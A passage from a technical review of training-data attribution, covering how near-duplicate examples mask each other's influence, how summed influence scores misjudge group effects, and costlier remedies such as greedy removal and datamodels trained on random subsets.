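| With distractors: dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors: EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Rules: dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
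| Rules: EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

For the dot product in the basic task, changing the loss raises recall from 0.07 to 0.99 even though every token still counts. Irrelevant tokens did little harm once the relevant ones had gradients of a normal size, so saturation seems a better explanation than dilution alone. Selecting tokens matters more with distractors, partly because the distractors are only about 12 tokens long and averaging over all tokens favours short documents. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raises the dot product's recall from 0.05 to 0.85.

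The distractors also show how saturation can reverse a ranking. TRAK computes its gradients from log-odds but then multiplies each document's score by roughly $1-p$, averaged over the document, to return to cross-entropy. This factor was between 0.007 and 0.009 for the real documents, which the model had memorised, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors, which it fitted poorly. The multiplication therefore weights a distractor about 20 times as heavily as a real document, and TRAK's recall with distractors was almost exactly zero. Without distractors, TRAK's recall still fell from 0.89 to 0.07, but dropping the factor made hardly any difference, so that decline must have another cause.

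These results don't measure masking, because the documents that state a fact are paraphrases rather than near-copies, and the amount of training per document changes with the number of documents. Yu and colleagues kept the total number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model went through each document 200 times when a fact had one document but only four times when it had 50. Saturation is probably weaker with 50 documents, which may be why the dot product improved slightly.

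Recall doesn't measure leave-one-out effects, so a perfect estimate of those effects might score all 50 documents near zero and have very low recall. Ranking all 50 at the top identifies the source of the answer but doesn't show that the answer depends on any single document. To isolate masking, someone would have to retrain the model once without one of the documents and once without all 50.

### Examples that state a fact without teaching it

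Yu and colleagues did remove training examples on another benchmark. They trained a smaller language model, mT5-small, on about 1.56 million short examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. Annotations mark 11,522 of the training examples as stating one of those facts. They used each method to select 11,522 examples to remove, then retrained the model eight times without them. Models retrained on the full data correctly answered an average of 86% of the 50 questions about these facts.

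| Examples removed | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chosen by dot product, cross-entropy | 7 |
| Chosen by dot product, log-odds | 22 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 30 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 |
| Chosen by TRAK, usual version | 8 |
| Chosen by TRAK, log-odds | 40 |
| Chosen by keyword search | 15 |
| All examples annotated as stating the facts | 9 |

(For the last two rows, there were three retraining runs instead of eight.)

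Removing every annotated example lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Keyword search had found 76% of the annotated examples, and removing its selection lowered accuracy by 15 points. The log-odds rankings included at most 27% of them, but removing the sets they selected lowered accuracy far more. So an example can state the fact being tested and still deserve a low score. Masking by the other annotated examples can't be the main reason here, because they were all removed together. Unannotated examples may have taught the same facts.

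The successful rankings also included examples with a different kind of influence. When Yu and colleagues removed the examples chosen with log-odds, accuracy on other facts about the same type of relation fell by 8 to 15 points. Some of the top-ranked examples apparently taught the model what kind of answer a question requires, rather than the answer itself.

### How near-duplicates change an example's effect on itself

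In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and their colleagues examined masking more directly. They measured influence entirely by retraining, so saturated gradients could not affect the results.

The researchers built a dataset of 1,500 question-and-answer records. One thousand were unique. The other 500 came from 100 further questions, each with five near-duplicate answers: the original and four copies, each with one randomly chosen token replaced. They then fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, 1,000 times, including each record in a training run with a probability of one half. The influence of one record on another is the average loss on the second record in runs without the first, minus the average loss in runs with it. A record's influence on itself, called self-influence, is a common measure of how much a model has memorised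 it.

| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the generated answer to the training answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Near-duplicates cut a record's self-influence to about a third, yet the model reproduced the answers to records with near-duplicates five times as well. Anyone using self-influence to find memorised text would therefore have judged the most exposed records to be the safest.

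The missing influence had spread to the near-duplicates. A unique record typically had nine times as much influence on itself as the next most influential record did, but when a record had near-duplicates, the top two had almost equal influence. In one case detailed by Meeus and colleagues, the five most influential records were the record itself and its four near-duplicates.

The one-parameter model predicts a drop of similar size. With the penalty $\theta^2$, adding a unique example raises the prediction by 0.5. If the example has four copies, each present with probability one half, adding it raises the prediction by 0.119 on average, about a quarter as much. The drop in the language model was a little smaller, as expected with near-copies. Self-influence stays well above zero in both cases because the four duplicates are rarely all present at once. Removing the record from the full dataset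 would probably have had a smaller effect.

Meeus and colleagues also looked for natural near-duplicates in CIFAR-10. They trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of 20,000 images and searched for images on which two training images had almost equal influence. The image with the narrowest gap had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a different image had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The two were visibly near-duplicates, as were the pairs for the five images with the next narrowest gaps.

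### Similar images and leaked test images

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of the data. For a given test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts a classifier's output from the list of training images in its subset. Each training image's weight in the formula estimates its influence on that output. The images with the largest positive weights tended to look like the test image and belong to the same class, while those with the most negative weights often looked like it but belonged to another class.

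The weights revealed leakage between the training and test sets. For each test image in CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues took the ten training images with the largest weights and asked nine people whether any came from the same scene as the test image. For about 10% of the test images, more than half said yes, and many of the pairs were near-duplicates. On a dataset of satellite images, where coordinates show whether two pictures cover the same place, using the weights identified more of the leaked images than searching for nearest neighbours in a neural network's representation.

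Influence functions often failed to find similar images in the same data. Ilyas and colleagues don't determine whether the cause was masking, saturated gradients, a poor approximation of the Hessian or something else. Their own method could also miss near-duplicates, depending on the size of the random subsets. For one test image, a group of near-duplicates had large weights when each classifier trained on 10% of the data, but not when it trained on 50%.

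Their explanation is that large training subsets usually contain enough similar pictures that no single one gets much weight. This masking is weaker in smaller subsets. If a picture has four near-duplicates, the chance that all four are missing from a classifier's training subset is about 6% when the subset is half of the data and about 66% when it is a tenth.

Small subsets aren't always better, however. Ilyas and colleagues point out that an unusual test image may depend on just a few training images. If most subsets leave those out, the formula may spread the credit over a large group of less important images.

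They also tested how well different rankings identify the training images that a prediction depends on. For a fifth of the test images, removing 40 or fewer training images chosen by their weights was enough to make the classifier wrong. The best alternative ranking required removing more than 600 to reach the same share. The alternatives were two gradient-based methods, influence functions and TracIn, and similarity in a network's representation.

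### Retraining image generators

*Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) compares visual similarity with gradient-based scores more directly. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. The paper uses the fact that retraining such a model on much less data barely changes the image it produces from a given random seed, as long as the removed data weren't influential.

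For each of 20 generated images, the researchers removed the 2% of training images that a method ranked highest. They retrained the model from scratch without any of the removed images and generated the 20 images again from the same seeds. If the ranking is good, the new images should differ from the originals more than they would after random removal. The researchers repeated this six times for each method and scored the result from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no better than random removal.

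| Ranking | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity, CLIP | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| Visual similarity, DINO | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| Gradients, D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| Gradients, DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| Unlearning, MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

CLIP and DINO are networks that map similar images to similar vectors. D-TRAK and DAS adapt TRAK to diffusion models. MUCS, the new method, makes the model forget the generated image, then finds the training images whose loss changes most.

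Removing look-alikes changed the generated images more than removing random images did, so visual similarity clearly carries some information about influence. But on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, the images ranked highest by gradient-based methods were more influential than the look-alikes, and on COCO the two groups were about equally influential. Each removal covered a large group, up to 1,000 images per generated image on CIFAR-10, so masking within a small cluster probably explains little of the gap. More likely, some look-alikes share features with the generated image that the model didn't use to produce it.

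When Serrà and colleagues added similarity rankings to MUCS, the score rose from 0.757 to 0.801 on COCO but fell from 0.897 to 0.713 on CIFAR-10. MUCS also divides each change in loss by the losses before and after, so that a training image with a low loss isn't at a disadvantage. Using the plain difference instead lowered the score on COCO by 5.7%.

Liu and colleagues' method leaves out the model's error on the training image, and it outperformed the best earlier unlearning method on two of the same three datasets. *GUDA* (2026) attributes generated images to whole groups of training images. It found that average CLIP similarity could compete with other methods at ordering the top few groups, but was typically worse at identifying the most influential one.

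## Adding up scores over a group of similar examples

An analyst who already knows which training examples form a cluster can add up their scores to estimate the cluster's effect. For influence functions, this total can be far too small or far too large, depending on whether the analyst is removing the group from the training set or adding it.

### Why researchers add scores

Addition follows directly from the derivation of the influence function. If every member of a group $S$ gets the same small extra weight, the gradients of the members add up, and so do the scores:

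$$I(S)=\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=\sum_{z\in S}I(z).$$

The sum is accurate for tiny changes in weight, but not necessarily for the removal of the whole group.

Adding scores also takes little compute, because the same inverse Hessian can be used for every group. A training set of 50,000 examples contains about $2.7\times10^{40}$ groups of ten, but the group with the highest total is easy to find because it consists of the ten examples with the highest scores. For this reason, Rubinstein and Hopkins list additivity alongside accuracy and speed as a property an attribution method should have.

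The linear datamodeling score, a common benchmark for influence estimates, measures how well summed scores predict the results of retraining on random subsets of the training data. Hu and colleagues ask whether a high result means that a method is accurate or only that it fits the assumption that influence is additive.

### Removing copies and adding copies

Published descriptions of the error seem to contradict each other, sometimes within a single paper. Heo and colleagues write in their introduction that summing overestimates the effect of near-duplicates, and later that it underestimates the effect of groups of similar examples. Both statements are correct because the first is about adding examples to a training set and the second about removing them.

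Suppose the five-copy model starts with only the penalty $\theta^2$ and no data, and the copies are added one at a time. The prediction at $x=1$ rises by 0.500, 0.167, 0.083, 0.050 and 0.033, for a total of 0.833. Scoring each copy by adding it alone to the empty training set measures the first and largest step every time, so the five scores sum to 2.5. If each score instead comes from removing one copy from the full training set, it measures the last and smallest step, and the sum is 0.167.

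Influence functions make both errors larger, because they use the slope at the starting point instead of a whole step.

| Change to the training set | Sum of five influence scores | Sum of five exact single effects | Actual change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all five copies | 0.139 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| Add five copies to an empty set | 5.000 | 2.500 | 0.833 |
| Add five more copies to the first five | 0.139 | 0.119 | 0.076 |

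The influence function predicts a change of 0.139 both for removing the five copies and for adding five more, because it extends the tangent of a flattening curve in both directions. This prediction is too small by a factor of 6 for removal and too large by a factor of 1.8 for addition.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) had already noted in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that influence estimates, which understate the effect of removing a group from the training data, overstate the effect of adding one. A publisher with many near-copies of one article would therefore get too little credit from scores that estimate the effect of removing them, and too much from scores that estimate the effect of adding them.

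### How well sums work on real groups

Koh and colleagues were mainly interested in removal, and they expected masking to make the sums inaccurate. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and images. They built 1,700 groups from each dataset, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Some groups contained examples with similar inputs, similar gradients or the same label, and others contained examples that had extreme influence scores or were chosen at random. Koh and colleagues then retrained the models, leaving out one group at a time.

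The summed scores usually underestimated the actual effect of removing a group, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. They also worked for naturally occurring groups, such as the sentence pairs written by each crowdworker, where the rank correlation with the actual effect was between 0.77 and 0.86.

Koh and colleagues could not explain why the correlation was so strong. Rubinstein and Hopkins later offered an explanation. If the sums understate every group's effect by roughly the same factor, they still rank the groups correctly.

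Near-duplicates can break this pattern because the factor depends on how much other data supports the same prediction. For a linear classifier, Koh and colleagues prove that the Newton estimate for removing $m$ identical copies equals the summed score divided by $1-mh$, where $h$ is the leverage weighted by the curvature of the loss. They also build a dataset in which this divisor varies so much between groups of copies that the summed scores predict the Newton estimates poorly. For the same reason, the nine copies in the earlier example had a lower total score than the unique example, even though they contributed more.

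Logistic regression is also a fairly easy test. In the classifier version of the five-copy model, removing all the copies lowers $\theta$ by 0.78, and the sum predicts a fall of 0.51. The sum captures 65% of the change, compared with 17% under the squared error. When Koh and colleagues removed a cluster from a real dataset, similar examples may well have remained in the training data.

### Correcting the parameter shift

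One way to improve the sum is to predict the change in parameters with a second-order approximation instead of a linear one. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) does this by keeping the next term in the expansion. That term involves the Hessians of the removed examples, so it accounts for some of the overlap between them.

Linear regression shows how much one extra term can achieve. Hu and colleagues prove that the summed score is the first term of an infinite series for the exact group effect. When all $c$ copies of an example leave and the target is linear in the parameters, the series is

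$$E(S)=\Big(\sum_{z\in S}I(z)\Big)\big(1+ch+(ch)^2+(ch)^3+\dots\big),$$

where $ch$ is the cluster's joint leverage. A second-order correction keeps the first two terms in the brackets. With a joint leverage of 0.1, the plain sum gives 90% of the true effect and the correction raises this to 99%. With the joint leverage of $5/6$ in the five-copy model, the correction raises the estimate only from 0.139 to 0.255, when the true effect is 0.833. Reaching 90% of the true effect would take 13 terms.

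Basu and colleagues tested their correction with logistic regression on handwritten digits, using a test image that the model had misclassified. When they removed examples from a single class, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by at least 15% at every group size. When they removed half of the training data, it improved the correlation by more than 55%.

The results for a small neural network were much worse. Both the plain sums and the corrected estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the retraining results. Heo and colleagues suggest this is because a neural network's trained parameters may not change smoothly as the weights of the examples change, so adding a higher-order term can make the estimate less stable.

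### Interactions between pairs of examples

Heo and colleagues leave the estimated parameter shift alone and correct the other straight-line approximation, the one for the target. Let

$$u(z)=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

be the influence function's estimate of how the parameters move when $z$ leaves. A group's estimated shift is the sum of its members' shifts. If $H_f$ is the Hessian of the target, expanding the target to second order gives

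$$E(S)\approx\sum_{z\in S}I(z)+\frac12\sum_{z\in S}\sum_{z'\in S}\kappa(z,z'),\qquad \kappa(z,z')=u(z)^\top H_f\,u(z').$$

The first sum is the ordinary group score. $\kappa$ measures the interaction between two examples. It is positive when they move the parameters in similar directions and the target curves upward along those directions. The double sum also pairs each example with itself.

Adding the group to the training set instead moves the parameters the opposite way, so the estimated benefit is the first sum minus half of the double sum. For near-duplicates with positive interactions, the correction therefore moves both estimates in the right direction, raising the harm of removing the group and lowering the benefit of adding it.

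The sign of the interaction depends on the labels. For binary logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, Heo and colleagues derive

$$\kappa(a,b)=(p_a-y_a)(p_b-y_b)\;x_a^\top H^{-1}H_fH^{-1}x_b,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of label 1. The last factor is positive when the inputs are similar in the sense that the formula measures. Suppose the model predicts 0.7 for both examples. If both labels are 1, the errors are $-0.3$ and $-0.3$, so their product is 0.09 and the examples are redundant. If one label is 0, the errors are $-0.3$ and $0.7$, so the product is $-0.21$ and the examples complement each other. Heo and colleagues extend the result to neural networks by replacing the inputs with the gradients of the network's outputs.

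The formula also suggests a weakness in correcting for redundancy, since the correction is likely to be smallest for the copies that a model has learned best. The interaction contains the product of two errors, so it shrinks faster than the scores as the model fits the examples better. If both errors fall to a tenth of their size, each score falls to about a tenth but the interaction falls to a hundredth.

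### Tests on groups of similar examples

Heo and colleagues deliberately chose groups for which adding up scores was likely to fail. Each group consisted of a random training example and the examples for which the trained model gave the most similar outputs. Most groups had 400 members. They built 50 groups for each of six combinations of dataset and model. The combinations covered three image datasets, two regression datasets, and models ranging from logistic regression to a small convolutional network. For each group, they retrained the model from scratch without it and measured the change in average test loss.

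The interaction term improved the rank correlation in all six settings, by as much as 0.67. Plain influence scores did well for some of the digit models, but their correlation was close to zero in the harder settings. Summed TRAK and TracIn scores were about as accurate as plain influence scores. Basu and colleagues' correction gave unstable results, and combining it with the interaction term either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

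This is the most direct evidence that allowing for interactions helps with groups of similar examples, although these groups were not clusters of near-duplicates. Two different photographs can produce nearly identical outputs if the model confidently assigns both to the same class.

The choice of target may also have favoured the correction. Training has already lowered the loss on data much like the test set, so the gradient of the average test loss may be small, which would make the influence scores small too. Hu and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where the target is the training loss itself, the gradient is zero at the optimum and every example scores zero. The interaction term can still be positive because it uses the target's curvature. The improvement could be smaller for a single test example with a large gradient.

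### The correction on five copies

A better ranking doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size. In the five-copy model, let the target be the test loss $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2$. The fitted parameter is $5/6$, where the target's gradient is $-1/6$ and its second derivative is 1. The influence function estimates that removing all five copies will lower $\theta$ by $5/36$, or about 0.139.

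The ordinary group score is $\tfrac16\times\tfrac{5}{36}=0.023$. The interaction term adds $\tfrac12\times(\tfrac{5}{36})^2=0.010$, for a total of 0.033. The actual increase in the loss is 0.486, nearly 15 times as much.

The correction adds so little because it still uses the shift of 0.139, but the parameter actually falls by 0.833. The next table combines four estimates of the shift with the two ways of predicting the target.

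| Estimate of the parameter shift | Size of the shift | Loss increase, straight line | Loss increase, with the target's curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed influence scores | 0.139 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| Sum of exact single removals | 0.167 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| Second-order correction | 0.255 | 0.042 | 0.075 |
| Exact shift for the group | 0.833 | 0.139 | 0.486 |

Neither correction is enough alone. Even with the exact shift, a linear estimate gives an increase of only 0.139. Including the target's curvature fixes this, but the curvature term is proportional to the square of the shift. The summed scores make the shift 6 times too small, so they make the curvature term 36 times too small.

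The correction works better when the copies affect the prediction less. With a penalty of $10\,\theta^2$, the plain estimate is 0.148, the corrected estimate is 0.173, and the true increase is 0.278.

### Using the group's own curvature

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) corrects the shift by accounting for the curvature that the total loss no longer has once the group is removed, as a Newton step does. To avoid inverting a new Hessian for each group, the method keeps the direction of the ordinary estimate and recalculates only how far the parameters move along it. It can also split a group into two clusters and adjust the distance for each separately.

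For exact copies in linear regression, one direction is enough because all the copies push the parameters the same way. The recalculated distance is then the ordinary distance divided by $1-ch$, which is the factor missing from the sum. In the five-copy model, this changes the estimated shift from 0.139 to the correct 0.833. But Choi and colleagues still approximate the target with a straight line, so their estimate for the test loss would be 0.139. Combining their shift with Heo and colleagues' treatment of the target gives 0.486, the exact answer in this model.

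Choi and colleagues removed random groups of examples from three image datasets and measured the accuracy of their predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions. For a logistic regression that distinguishes dogs from fish, the median $R^2$ was 0.891 with one adjusted direction and 0.945 with two, both better than the plain sum. However, they compared their predictions with a model that they had adjusted, rather than retrained from scratch, after removing the group. The adjustment penalised changes to the model's outputs and parameters. The results therefore don't show how well the method predicts the effect of removing near-duplicates and retraining.

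Choi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that a sum is unreliable. Across random groups of equal size, the error tended to be larger when the members' scores varied more. This makes sense for mixed groups, where large positive and negative scores can cancel. But exact copies have identical scores, so an analyst who relied on this sign would miss their redundancy, even when the sum is wrong by a factor of six.

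### Choosing data to add

Adding interactions to the score has a practical use in choosing training data, where the aim is to find a set of examples that help together. As in GREATS, Heo and colleagues choose examples one at a time. They start from an empty selection $S$ and give each remaining candidate the score

$$I(z)-\sum_{z'\in S}\kappa(z,z')-\tfrac12\,\kappa(z,z).$$

The middle term penalises candidates that resemble earlier choices. The last term depends on the candidate alone and penalises a large parameter shift.

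In the five-copy model with no data yet and the test loss as the target, the first copy scores 0.5 and the second scores $-0.5$, while their actual benefits are 0.375 and 0.069. The second score has the wrong sign because the influence function predicts that one copy will move $\theta$ to 1 and a second will move it to 2. The resulting selection is still reasonable, since the rule takes one copy and then ranks any other example with a positive score above a second copy.

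Heo and colleagues first tried the interaction rule on small image classifiers, choosing from a pool of 5,000 training images. When they selected a small number of images by individual influence scores, most came from a few classes, and the retrained classifier did worse than one trained on randomly chosen images. When they used the interaction rule, the mix of classes was about as balanced as in a random sample, and the retrained classifiers had a lower test loss.

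They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They chose 13,534 examples, or 5%, from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers, separately for each of seven tasks in mathematics, common sense, science and reading.

| Selection method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Algebra questions (AQuA) | Average over seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.75 | 24.65 | 63.00 |
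| Summed influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 57.31 |
| Gradient cosines (LESS) | 41.83 | 8.82 | 61.17 |
| Text similarity, RDS+ | 58.44 | 24.65 | 61.09 |
| Text similarity, NV-Embed | 57.97 | 8.43 | 61.82 |
| Influence with interactions | 52.69 | 30.94 | 66.85 |

The interaction rule beat random choice on all seven tasks and did best on five. Summed influence did worse than random choice on average, and school mathematics accounts for more than two thirds of the difference. On that task, the two methods based on text similarity did best. Heo and colleagues suspect this is because the math problems are so uniform that examples with very similar wording are the most useful.

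The interaction rule and summed influence used the same gradients and the same partly trained model, so comparing them is informative. But the interaction rule also penalises both similarity to earlier choices and large individual shifts, so the 9.54-point gain in the average may not come entirely from avoiding redundant examples. The selection step alone took about 50 seconds per task.

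## Methods that find masked examples, and their cost

All the group estimates so far require the analyst to choose a group first. Without one, the analyst can search for the set of examples whose removal changes the target most, or measure each example's effect with some of the other examples also removed. In the second method, an example's near-duplicates are sometimes among those removed, so they can't always make up for its absence. Both methods usually take far more compute than an ordinary influence score.

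### Removing one example at a time

The simplest search is greedy removal. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed it for influential sets in 2021, and it closely resembles the stepwise deletion that Belsley, Kuh and Welsch recommended for outliers. It repeats three steps:

1. Score every remaining example by its effect on the target.
2. Remove the example with the highest score.
3. Refit the model to the remaining data and return to step 1.

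The search stops after a chosen number of removals or when no example has a positive score. An ordinary ranking does the first step once and takes all its examples from the resulting list.

Refitting matters when the members of a cluster differ slightly. Suppose five examples share the input $(1,0)$ but have the labels 1.2, 1, 1, 1 and 0.8. A lone example has the input $(0,1)$ and the label 1. The penalty is the same as before, and the test input is $(1,\,0.1)$. The table shows how much each removal would lower the test prediction.

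| Step | Label 1.2 | Each label 1 | Label 0.8 | Lone example | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.033 | −0.007 | 0.050 | Label 1.2 |
| 2 | – | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.050 | A label 1 |
| 3 | – | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.050 | A label 1 |
| 4 | – | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.050 | The last label 1 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.400 | 0.050 | Label 0.8 |

An ordinary ranking uses only the first row. Its top five include the lone example but not the one labelled 0.8, and removing them lowers the prediction by 0.483. Greedy removal finds the whole cluster and lowers the prediction by 0.833. The example labelled 0.8 looks slightly harmful at first, but by the end it alone supports the cluster's entire contribution.

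### Regressions that a few points can reverse

Huang and colleagues tested greedy removal on six linear regressions, three with simulated data and three with real data. In each one, removing some set of at most 1% of the points reverses the sign of a slope. A method passes if removing the points it chose and refitting the model reverses that sign. The tests used two scores, the influence function and the exact leave-one-out effect, each with both a single ranking and greedy removal. They also included two optimisation programs, NetApprox and FH-Gurobi, which are discussed below.

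| Method | Passed, out of six | Time for 75,000 points and 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function, single ranking | 1 | 0.03 seconds |
| Exact effects, single ranking | 2 | 0.05 seconds |
| Influence function, greedy removal | 5 | 63 seconds |
| Exact effects, greedy removal | 6 | 76 seconds |
| NetApprox | 5 | 60 minutes |
| FH-Gurobi | 1 | 4 minutes |
| FH-Gurobi, warm start | 4 | over an hour with only 10 features |

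(The times come from a separate simulated dataset, on a laptop-class processor.)

One of the simulated datasets contains something close to a cluster of near-duplicates. It has 1,000 points that follow a downward slope and ten more bunched together far to the right, which make the overall line slope upwards. Both single rankings chose eight of the ten clustered points and two ordinary ones. Removing these left the slope at 0.279, because the two remaining distant points were enough to keep it positive. Greedy removal chose exactly the ten clustered points, and the slope fell to −0.99.

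Greedy removal with influence functions failed on only one dataset, and the cause was a single distant point rather than masking. That point, at $x=y=10^6$, determines the slope of a line fitted to it and 1,000 others. The line passes almost exactly through it, so the point's error is tiny, and Huang and colleagues prove that its influence score tends to zero as it moves further out. The perfectly fitted unique example in the earlier discussion of saturated gradients has the same problem. Refitting cannot help if the first scores already pick out the wrong example.

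The test was fairly lenient because any small set that reversed the slope counted as a success, even if it wasn't the most influential. The datasets were also chosen to illustrate failures, and every method passed on two other real datasets. Still, Huang and colleagues could not find a realistic dataset on which greedy removal with exact effects failed. They recommend it for linear regression, along with a plot of the data, which would have immediately shown most of the troublesome points.

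### Greedy removal in classifiers and neural networks

This search is unusually easy in linear regression because a formula gives every exact leave-one-out effect without refitting. In other models, exact scores would require a new training run for every remaining example at every step. For their classifiers, Hu and colleagues therefore used influence functions to compute the scores and retrained only after each removal.

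The researchers compared greedy removal with a single ranking on three standard datasets. They used a linear regression for the strength of 1,030 concrete samples, a logistic regression for 3,254 simulated waveforms, and a small neural network for 5,000 handwritten digits. For each of 50 test examples, they used both methods to choose sets of training examples of various sizes, then retrained without each set. At every size and on every dataset, greedy removal changed the target more on average and had the larger effect on more of the test examples.

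The search was slow even for a neural network with only about 100,000 parameters. Hu and colleagues averaged the results of five networks to reduce random variation. Removing one image at a time would have taken roughly 10,000 training runs, so they removed five at a time and continued training from the previous parameters instead of starting again. Finding sets of up to 50 images for the 50 test images still took about 28 hours on one graphics processor. The search has to start again for each new prediction, so it would be impractical for a model that takes weeks to train.

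None of the three datasets had planted duplicates, but Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment with artificial data that comes closer to that case. They added two clusters of 50 examples to the data for a linear regression. All 100 had the same input, but the labels were too high in one cluster and too low in the other. For sets of fewer than 50 examples, greedy removal and the single ranking did about equally well. For larger sets, greedy removal was clearly better because it rescored the remaining examples after removing one cluster.

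### When no copy scores high enough to go first

Exact copies are harder for greedy removal than near-copies because they all have the same score, so none stands out as the first to remove. Suppose the five copies all have the label 1 again, so each scores 0.033, and the training set also has five unique examples that each score 0.050 and don't interact with other examples. With a budget of five removals, the search removes the five unique examples, which lowers the prediction by 0.25. Removing the five copies instead would lower it by 0.833.

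A larger budget would solve this, because the search would eventually reach the copies and their scores would then rise quickly. But the budget needed grows with the number of unique examples that outrank a copy. With 100 copies, each starts with a score of 0.0001, and thousands of unimportant examples in a large training set could score higher. In a neural network, random variation between training runs could have the same effect.

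Hu and colleagues prove that greedy removal fails in their regression with two clusters of copies, where the members of the less important cluster have larger individual effects. The method removes one of these members first and cannot put it back. Their positive result for greedy removal covers only pairs of examples whose effects partly cancel, and it assumes that the top-scoring example belongs to the best pair.

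A greedy algorithm is guaranteed to achieve at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible result when returns are diminishing (submodularity), meaning that an example adds no more to a large set than it would to a smaller one. Removing copies has increasing returns instead, since each removal in the running example lowers the prediction more than the one before. Hu and colleagues conclude that finding even an approximately best set is probably hard.

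### Exact search

Checking every set would avoid the problem of a bad first choice, but there are far too many sets. For a study with 16,500 households, Huang and colleagues calculate that checking every set of 16 would take more than $10^{46}$ years at one second per set.

Optimisation programs are designed to rule out most sets without checking them. NetApprox, by Moitra and Rohatgi, goes through a grid of possible regression coefficients and calculates the least data that would have to be removed at each one for the chosen slope to reach zero. It allows a fraction of a point to be removed. FH-Gurobi, by Freund and Hopkins, uses a commercial solver that repeatedly divides up the space of possible solutions. Its warm-start version first solves the problem with fractional removals, then starts from that solution when solving for whole points.

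These programs did worse than greedy removal in the six tests. On measurements of sparrows, NetApprox correctly estimated that removing one bird would reverse a slope, but it identified the wrong bird. On the gene data, the warm-start version returned the right number of cells, 172, but removing them left the slope just above zero. Both programs apply only to the sign of a coefficient in least-squares regression, so they can't be used on a neural network.

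Any search for the most influential set will return a set, even if the data contain nothing unusual. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig derive how large the greatest influence is likely to be by chance in linear regression, so that an analyst can test whether the set a search found is exceptionally influential. The test doesn't make the search itself easier.

### Retraining on random subsets

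Greedy removal starts with the full training set and shrinks it a little at a time. The datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues instead rely on models trained on random subsets of the data. Each subset contains a fixed fraction of the examples, so it usually leaves out some of an example's duplicates.

Let $S_j$ be the $j$th random subset and $f_j$ the output of the model trained on it. For a classifier, the output is the margin, the raw score for the correct class minus the highest raw score for any other class. A regression then predicts this output from the list of examples in the subset:

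$$\min_{w}\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(w_0+\sum_{i\in S_j}w_i-f_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of example $i$. The last term is a penalty that pushes small weights to exactly zero, based on the assumption that most examples don't matter to a given prediction. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, 10,000 models gave better predictions than 300,000 models without the penalty. However, the penalty could also set the weight of a heavily masked copy to zero.

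Without the penalty, and with enough models, $w_i$ is essentially the average output with example $i$ minus the average output without it. In the running example, if $k$ other copies are present, a copy is one of $k+1$, so by the earlier formula its effect is $\frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}$.

For $c=5$ with the regularisation fixed, suppose each of the other four copies is present with probability one half. The chances of finding 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them are $\tfrac1{16}$, $\tfrac4{16}$, $\tfrac6{16}$, $\tfrac4{16}$ and $\tfrac1{16}$, so the average effect is

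$$\tfrac1{16}\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac4{16}\cdot\tfrac16+\tfrac6{16}\cdot\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac4{16}\cdot\tfrac1{20}+\tfrac1{16}\cdot\tfrac1{30}\approx0.119.$$

This is more than three times the leave-one-out effect of 0.033. (Datamodels use subsets of a fixed size, so the copies' presence is not quite independent, but the difference is negligible in a large training set.)

This takes a great deal of compute. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on halves of the training set and 1.5 million on tenths. Each of these two groups took about as much compute as training on the full set 150,000 times. Including classifiers trained on other fractions and on a second dataset of satellite images, they trained about four million networks. This was possible because each network was small and took about 17 seconds to train on half of CIFAR-10. A machine with eight graphics processors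 could train 40,000 a day, so the 300,000 would take about a week.

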